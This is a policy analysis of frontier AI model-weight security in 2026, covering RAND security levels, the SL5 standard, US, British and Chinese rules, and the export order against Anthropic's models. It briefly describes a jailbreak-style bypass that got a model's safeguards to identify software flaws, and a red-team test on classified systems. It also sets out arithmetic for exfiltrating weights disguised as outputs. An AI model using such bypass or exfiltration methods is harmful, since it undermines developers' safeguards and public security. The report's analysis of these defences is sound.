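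Public services are harder to cap because they send out so much legitimate data. Suppose a service sends 10,000 customers 50 tokens a second each, at about four bytes per token. That comes to about 173 gigabytes a day, so a thief who could disguise weights as answers at that rate could copy all 2 terabytes in about 12 days. The company would have to notice that the outputs were no longer real answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others considered them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

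The arithmetic also leaves out other routes for theft, such as carrying out a disk or stealing a less protected copy during a transfer to a new data centre. A cap on the network does not stop these. It mainly slows theft, which helps only if someone is watching for the leak.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND offered its levels as a guide, not a standard that companies could comply with. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published a first draft of such a standard for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in ten families as an addition to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls. OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to the draft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every requirement.

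The task force wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to do so. The draft focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. It is designed mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would get much of a model's value from the research the model does internally, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet.

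The design centres on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks, for training and internal use. Smaller "weight enclaves" within it contain the only machines that can read the weights. Code must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it can run in an enclave, and nobody may write programs there interactively. Experiments that AI models devise run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. A hardware limit on data leaving each enclave is meant to hold even if every other defence fails.

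Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and any transfer that exceeds the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. The draft mentions a speculative alternative in which separate sites exchange their updates once a day by courier. It leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links well enough to avoid this restriction.

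The rooms follow US rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding blocks stray radio signals, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. At least two people with the highest of five grades of clearance must be present. But these are private clearances, and the draft leaves open whether a company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

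Chips are a further obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation, to protect the weights even when the computer around them is compromised or an attacker has physical access. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial suppliers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Since new hardware features take years to develop, AI companies would have to persuade chip designers to add them well before they are needed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, chip providers are among the taskforce's participants.

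Gekker and colleagues go further and propose hardware that keeps custody of the weights. They suggest that this could also support international agreements by letting states verify promises about where a model is and who can use it. The SL5 draft offers no comparable assurance. The company's own security chief or site manager certifies each facility, and the draft raises the question of whether self-certification means much compared with government accreditation. A foreign government would have even less reason to rely on that certification.

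Other organisations are studying the security of data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study, treats the centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. It lists states and skilled insiders among the likely attackers. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, compares AI data centres with older high-performance computing sites to find security gaps.

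### Secrets in people's heads, and models in sealed buildings

Two more RAND studies from the summer of 2026 fill gaps in the original scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scale to algorithmic insights and drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. They identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new, such as coaxing information out of a researcher in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources. Several vectors, including exposed passwords and former employees, seemed feasible even for the weakest attackers because they depend on the defender's mistakes.

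The five levels for insights rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second level, a team shares sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the fourth separates compartments by encryption. The fifth bans remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and may require employees to live on site. Nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a severe restriction in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. A company can choose different levels for weights and insights, and the study gives the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

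RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. RAND says companies or governments can already use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The facilities it describes have strict internal partitions and data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction.

This is consistent with the 2024 verdict because the task is narrower. These facilities only run existing models, on fixed software, with limited connections and little physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and its next step is detailed design and prototyping. Protecting a research laboratory, where hundreds of people change the code every day, remains much harder.

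### Where developers stand now

Outside observers place the leading companies around the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges their security broadly equivalent to SL3. The earlier *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most of them at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 might take five years of research and development. If the companies are at SL3, they might defeat a criminal gang but should not expect to stop a determined intelligence service.

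There is little public evidence for these estimates, because RAND's levels come with no certificate and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences. Their stated aims are more informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard of the time, which aimed to protect against criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes using "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It left out new methods that a state devises for a particular target. That aim is close to SL3, but it is not an inspector's finding. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

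*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a reported incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. RAND's SL3 requires suppliers with sensitive access to be as secure as the company itself, and this contractor apparently was not. The incident does not show that the model's weights were exposed, because people can use a model without access to its weights.

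RAND also counted one irretrievable leak, or arguably two, of models that were then among the most capable. The sources it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral. Meta had shared its model's weights with outside researchers, so the leak didn't require a break-in, and controls on authorised copies would have done more to prevent it than a stronger firewall.

### What stronger security costs

The most common objection to the upper levels is that they slow research. RAND acknowledges that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more convenience and productivity than the levels below it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures are costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the cost for a particular company.

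Anthropic recently made a visible sacrifice of this kind. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and more than 100 technical employees moved away from capabilities work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also said he was ready to extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

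As a rough calculation, suppose a company is 26 weeks ahead of a foreign rival and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the rival keeps working at full speed, a six-week delay to improve security cuts that lead to 20 weeks. With a 50% chance of theft, the company could expect to keep 13 weeks of lead without the delay. The delay therefore increases the expected lead only if it brings the chance of theft below 35%. If the chance was under 23% to begin with, even removing the risk entirely would not make up for the lost time. This is a demanding test for one model, but it becomes easier to meet if the improvements also protect later models. The calculation also ignores the harm a thief could do with the model and the alignment work Anthropic is doing in the same six weeks.

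Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence about the cost of security, particularly because Amodei called in the same essay for rules that would also slow competitors. Still, the jump counts against the idea that investors will punish any company that delays a model to make it safer.

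Researchers lose less time to security measures if they have well-designed tools for using the weights without reading them, and RAND thinks such tools can resolve much of the dispute over how many people should have access. The SL5 Task Force would have companies pay early for facilities and hardware but postpone the most disruptive restrictions until a model justifies them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, proposed a national effort to reach the top level. Public money could pay for buildings and research, but researchers would still lose time to stricter rules.

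### Whether any system in use can resist a determined state

Some of RAND's experts doubted that SL5 was achievable and said that no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced operations. Others thought SL3 would already stop every attacker. Such wide disagreement among specialists is a reason to distrust confident claims in either direction.

RAND lists several organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme. Isolating a system from the internet does not guarantee its security, because RAND's 38 attack vectors include access to air-gapped networks. A working model is also harder to isolate than an archive, because people have to send it questions and receive answers. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected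 system against a capable and determined state.

But security can be worthwhile without being perfect. If stealing a model takes one of a state's few top-priority operations instead of one of its hundred or more routine ones, the state has to give up another target to attempt it. It also needs more people and time, which creates more chances to make a mistake that the defender notices. This reply is persuasive for most targets, but it is weakest for a model that a rival government considers decisive, because the government would use its best people to steal it.

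The SL5 design therefore removes the public service. A company could keep its most capable research model in an enclave and sell access to a less sensitive one from ordinary data centres. This would protect only the research model, and it would be impractical if most of the company's income came from selling access to its best model.

### Open-weight models close behind

Another doubt is whether protecting a model is worth much when anyone can soon download a similar one. RAND agrees that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. If open-weight models trail the leading models by around half a year, as Lohn's estimate for Chinese models would suggest, even perfect security would keep a given set of capabilities exclusive for only about that long.

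General progress also shortens the advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power language models need to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival that starts six months later needs only about 60% as much computing power to reach the same level.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has made this objection more pressing because it came out only about five weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5. But release dates are a poor measure of the gap between two models. For security, the gap that matters is in dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and a model that is nearly as good at ordinary programming may still be well behind in these. If K3 owes part of its strength to extraction from American models, as US agencies allege, better defences against extraction would widen the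 gap and make the weights more worth guarding.

A six-month lead can also be valuable in itself. A company or government that has a model first can use the time to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them. If the model can do AI research, its owner may also use the time to build the next one and keep its lead. A thief who steals each new model as it appears avoids the six-month wait that a rival relying on open-weight releases faces each time.

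The SL5 Standard was written for an unreleased model with abilities that no open-weight model has. SL5 protection for a model with close open-weight equivalents would still cost a great deal, but it would keep little secret.

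## The American directives of June 2026, compared with British and Chinese policy

In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed two directives that made AI security an explicit priority of the US government. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already made it policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services. The June directives went further by giving agencies a long list of tasks, most due within 30 to 120 days. Neither directive requires AI companies in general to protect their model weights.

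### Mythos and the classified systems

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, traces the first directive to that announcement.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. An unnamed US official later gave a milder account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and intelligence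 agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test as a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker with the owner's permission, rather than an outside breach. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

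After finding a flaw, an intruder still needs working code to exploit it and a route to the vulnerable machine, which is hard to get on a network with no outside connection. A test team may start with access that a foreign spy would not have. Warner's account was secondhand and the official was anonymous, so neither account is strong evidence of how many systems were at risk. In both accounts, though, the model quickly found real weaknesses in some of the government's most sensitive computers. Warner spoke nine days after Trump signed the first directive, so his remark cannot have prompted it, although people in the government may have known earlier what Rudd told him.

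More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models. Their letter, quoted by the Associated Press (2026), called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories used rival models for the same work. If they were right, there was less to gain from restricting Mythos and more reason to repair government systems quickly, because attackers could turn to other models.

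### Executive Order 14409

The administration had nearly adopted a stronger version, which would have asked developers to share certain models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies in competing with China.

The final version, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reduced the period to 30 days. It requires agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack and defend computers. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model scores highly enough to count as a "covered frontier model". This decision depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen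 but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might be power companies or banks that need to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can use the same model against them. An analysis in Lawfare called this section of the order "conspicuously hands-off".

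The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another 30, the public would get the model 60 days after officials first saw it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so the government may get less.

Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order does not specify whether officials would receive the weights or only send the model questions. This makes a large difference to security, because handing over the weights would create another copy for spies to try to steal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

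One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but most of the tasks it assigns are meant to defend other computers from hackers. CISA must issue directives to civilian agencies and help hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better tools. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures may be useful, but they would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights.

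The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for not taking part. They also told developers to expect disadvantages from not taking part, such as a weaker position in bidding for government contracts.

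*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations, leaving the final decision with officials. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The tests could reasonably be kept secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing partners, who gain early access to a valuable product.

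### NSPM-11 and the rule against switching models off

The White House's national security memorandum of 5 June deals more directly with protecting AI systems. Section 4(c) orders military, energy and intelligence officials, along with the NSA, to partner with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help to vet employees, test companies' defences and improve data-centre security. They may also give the kind of technical support that arms manufacturers already receive. A company would probably need such help to reach the upper levels of RAND's scale, but it can decline the help, or accept the intelligence and refuse the tests.

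Two other provisions apply to the government's own AI. One orders a plan for new high-security computing facilities, including a range for testing AI in national security work. The facilities would depend on funding from Congress. The other requires a joint strategy and baseline security practices for the agencies that do national security work. These practices could also become an industry standard, because companies that sell to the agencies may have to meet them.

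The memorandum affects companies most through government purchasing. It bars companies from disabling an AI system on which US forces depend, or from making material changes to one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected these policies to reach companies as contract requirements.

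The rule arose from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contractual limits on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, argued that the government was using contracts to gain leverage over technology that it could neither build nor replace. He thought the rule settled who controls a model in use but not who decides which uses are lawful. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the memorandum had more in common with Biden's than the White House admitted, and doubted that people would trust this administration to follow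 the text.

The rule may also conflict with keeping model weights secret. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, so the surest way to comply is to put a copy in a facility that the government controls. This improves availability but creates another copy to guard, and an agency that uses models from several suppliers would need to guard a copy of each. The memorandum's planned high-security facilities could reduce the risk of theft, but they will take time to build.

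The approval requirement could also delay repairs. If a company discovers that users can trick its model into revealing secrets, it will want to fix the fault immediately, but a fix large enough to count as a material change would have to wait for approval. Agencies could solve this by writing an emergency procedure into the contract.

### Who has to act, and by when

The table separates the main orders to agencies from what companies have to do. The dates are calculated from the number of days each directive allows.

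| Task | Main officials or agencies responsible | Due in 2026 | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defence of military and other national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, Department of War | 2 July | No new duty |
| Issue directives for civilian federal systems | CISA | 2 July | No new duty; infrastructure operators may get tools |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July | May take part |
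| Create the classified benchmark and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August | May submit models |
| Plan computing facilities, some with high security | President's science adviser, budget office | 3 September | No new duty |
| Form partnerships to secure advanced AI | Department of War, Department of Energy, intelligence director, NSA | 3 October | May take part |
| Draft baseline security practices for national security AI | Intelligence director, Department of War, NSA | 3 October | May have to follow them to win contracts |
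| Prevent suppliers from disabling AI systems | All national security agencies | No date | Must accept the terms to keep the contract |

The agencies came close to meeting the deadline for the framework, which fell on a Saturday. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) appeared the following Monday. The think-tank article reported that officials had completed the framework in early August.

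It is much less clear whether agencies finished the other work on time. Some of the orders are so broad that an agency could hardly fail to meet them. The Department of War, for instance, had to "prioritize" the defence of its systems by taking appropriate action within 30 days. The benchmark is classified, so the public cannot judge its quality. The baseline practices had to go to White House officials for review by 3 October, but the memorandum sets no date for publishing them, so silence since then doesn't necessarily mean the agencies are late. September's joint warning about Chinese distillation was the kind of threat-sharing envisaged in section 4(c), but it is not evidence that the partnerships exist.

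Funding may be another obstacle. The Congressional Research Service noted that the executive order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

### The unpublished framework

The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. Under an explicit clause, the framework cannot be read as restricting open models that their developers have already released. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this could help Chinese open-source companies.

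Critics came to call the arrangement de facto licensing. The executive order does not require companies to apply, let officials refuse, or punish companies that go ahead anyway, as a licensing system normally would. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had planned open access but changed its plan at the government's request. On 8 July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

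In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argued that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. He accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration could have done the same, but he objected to a president controlling releases in secret and without a clear statute. With no public rules, a president could favour one company over another, or give a friendly organisation early access while refusing its opponents.

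The label fits the government's conduct in June and July better than it fits the text of the order. The experience of two companies is weak evidence of a general system, and a firm might delay a launch out of prudence. Still, Altman's statement shows that an official request changed a release, and a company that has just seen a rival lose its product may find it hard to refuse such a request. Informal control leaves companies worse off than licensing would in one respect, because a request is harder to challenge in court than a written refusal of a licence, which a company can usually contest.

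An analysis in Just Security had been more reassuring about the order in June. It argued that the president could not create a permit system unless an existing or new law authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an unauthorized one. That argument is persuasive for a formal permit, but courts rarely get to rule on requests that companies choose to comply with.

The framework was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose government also tests models before release.

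Meanwhile, Trump announced another informal body, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that it would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

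### The cryptography request

In early December the government went beyond the release of models and tried to influence what companies study. OpenAI and Anthropic had told officials about weaknesses in encryption that their models had found. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause such research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Hashim and colleagues reported that the agency also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

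Neither of the June directives gives the NSA power to halt a company's research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They maintained that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A pause could give banks, governments and others time to change their encryption before an attacker learns how to break it, but only if nobody else finds the same weakness in the meantime. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in a December essay that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She opposed slowing the research but supported careful disclosure. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and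 an unpublished weakness can help it break in.

The episode gives spies another reason to break into AI companies. A thief who copied a few pages of unpublished findings could obtain an attack on encryption without stealing the model that discovered it. A limit on outgoing data would hardly delay someone taking a short document.

### Voluntary partnership or mandatory security

The administration has mostly defended cooperation as the better way to protect both innovation and security. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Agencies can begin a partnership without waiting for Congress and can change its terms as models improve. A company may also be more open with officials who cannot fine it for what it reveals.

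According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review could fail if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Even high participation can leave a gap. If five companies own similar models and each has a 90% chance of accepting adequate protection, independently of the others, the chance that all five accept it is 59%. If any company declines, a foreign intelligence service seeking the technology can target that company.

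Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November) that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to companies as a private business decision. If the earlier legal analysis is right, a president who wanted to compel companies would have to rely on existing law or government contracts.

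*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would go further. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do in large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to buildings and models and check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. Suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

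Examiners could decide how much protection a particular model needs, which RAND's scale does not determine. They could also see a company's defences for themselves, which would make them a better check than the June directives. The comparison with nuclear plants is limited, though, because engineers can weigh nuclear material, while a model's hazard depends on what its users manage to make it do, and new techniques can draw out abilities that earlier tests missed. Foreign spies would also try to recruit examiners who had full access.

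Support for binding rules grew during the autumn. In an open letter of 16 September, advocacy groups including ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government set enforceable safety standards and to require independent audits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also urges governments to require developers, the services that run models, and even users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI's position fits the argument that a company will accept costly security more readily if its rivals have to pay for it too, but a large company may also find new rules easier to afford than a small competitor would.

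By December lawmakers had three substantial proposals to create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the commerce secretary stop a release. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay when developers release several new models a year.

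The case for a mandate is strongest for ordinary protections that companies already know how to provide, such as restricting access to weights and reporting breaches. Inspectors can check these, and a company that neglects them endangers people outside the company. Partnership makes more sense for defence against the most capable states, because nobody yet knows exactly what to require and companies need secret information and expertise that only the government has. Congress could therefore require the basic measures while agencies help willing companies with the rest.

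### Britain

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, putting them in the same category as energy and water. The designation gave operators priority help from the security agencies during an emergency, but imposed no new security duties on them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require operators of data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt to manage their risks and report serious incidents within 24 hours, or face large fines. The bill deals mainly with keeping essential services running, which a centre could do even while a thief copied a customer's model.

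Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises companies and helps them respond to attacks. It can warn an AI developer about a foreign intelligence service, but it does not license models or fine companies for weak defences. The government's 2025 code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI is voluntary.

The AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before their release. Participation is voluntary, yet Levi and colleagues consider the British government's role in testing more institutionalised than the American one. The institute's main job is to evaluate AI, while the US order assigns this task to agencies with many other duties. The institute also publishes some of its findings. But it cannot stop a release, and Britain depends on foreign companies for access to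 most of the leading models. If the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with other governments, British officials could lose some of that access without any change in British law.

### China

China relies more on law. Since 2017 its Cybersecurity Law has required companies that run networks to protect them under a five-grade scheme, with stricter duties for operators of critical infrastructure. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine for the gravest failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. They also added an article on AI that promises state support for research, training data and computing power, and calls for better monitoring of risks. The article sets goals for the state but does not specify how developers must guard their model weights. The duty to protect networks is binding, but it was not designed to prevent the theft of models.

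China's AI Safety Governance Framework, by contrast, is guidance. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The original version warned that attackers could steal or alter a model's parameters or plant a hidden backdoor, which is close to the American concern. It also listed foreign export restrictions among the dangers to China's AI supply chain. Chinese policy can thus treat measures that Washington adopts to protect its AI lead as a threat to AI security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so one document can easily cover accidents, foreign attacks and harmful content.

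China's controls on release are stricter than those in the American order. Under rules from 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules focus largely on content, including material that the authorities consider politically harmful. Passing the assessment does not show that a developer could protect an unreleased model from a foreign intelligence service.

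Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, so those weights can no longer be kept secret. Their unreleased models, customer data and the servers that run their services still need protection. Publishing weights does not prevent failures such as Chinese companies exposing Russian passwords and Chinese surveillance footage to Anthropic by forwarding their customers' requests.

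## The export order against Anthropic's models and security conditions on access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone, and public access to Fable returned on 1 July. Washington had used export controls on AI chips for years and had briefly planned to use them on model weights, but it had never enforced them against the use of a running model. The order also gave other governments a new security worry, because it showed that Washington could, within hours, cut off a service their defenders relied on.

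### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

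Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and permanent residents but includes some Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all users.

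The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

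Anthropic later found that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the other models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the results are right, this bypass gave foreign spies little that they could not get from a Chinese model. A more powerful bypass might still have existed, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent every bypass. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control office, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government did not publish that evaluation.

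On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos, as well as the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

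| Dates in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them about serious bypasses and supply computing power for government tests.

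### A private letter with legal force

The order was an "is-informed" letter. Exporters normally check a public list to see which destinations require a licence for their product. With an is-informed letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

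Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received one in 2025. The government does not publish the letters, so other companies cannot learn from them what to avoid. Kessler said that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send a letter.

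Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation under which BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. A risk that Russian intelligence might misuse Fable does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Canada, and the law firm could find no precedent for using that regulation against every foreign person.

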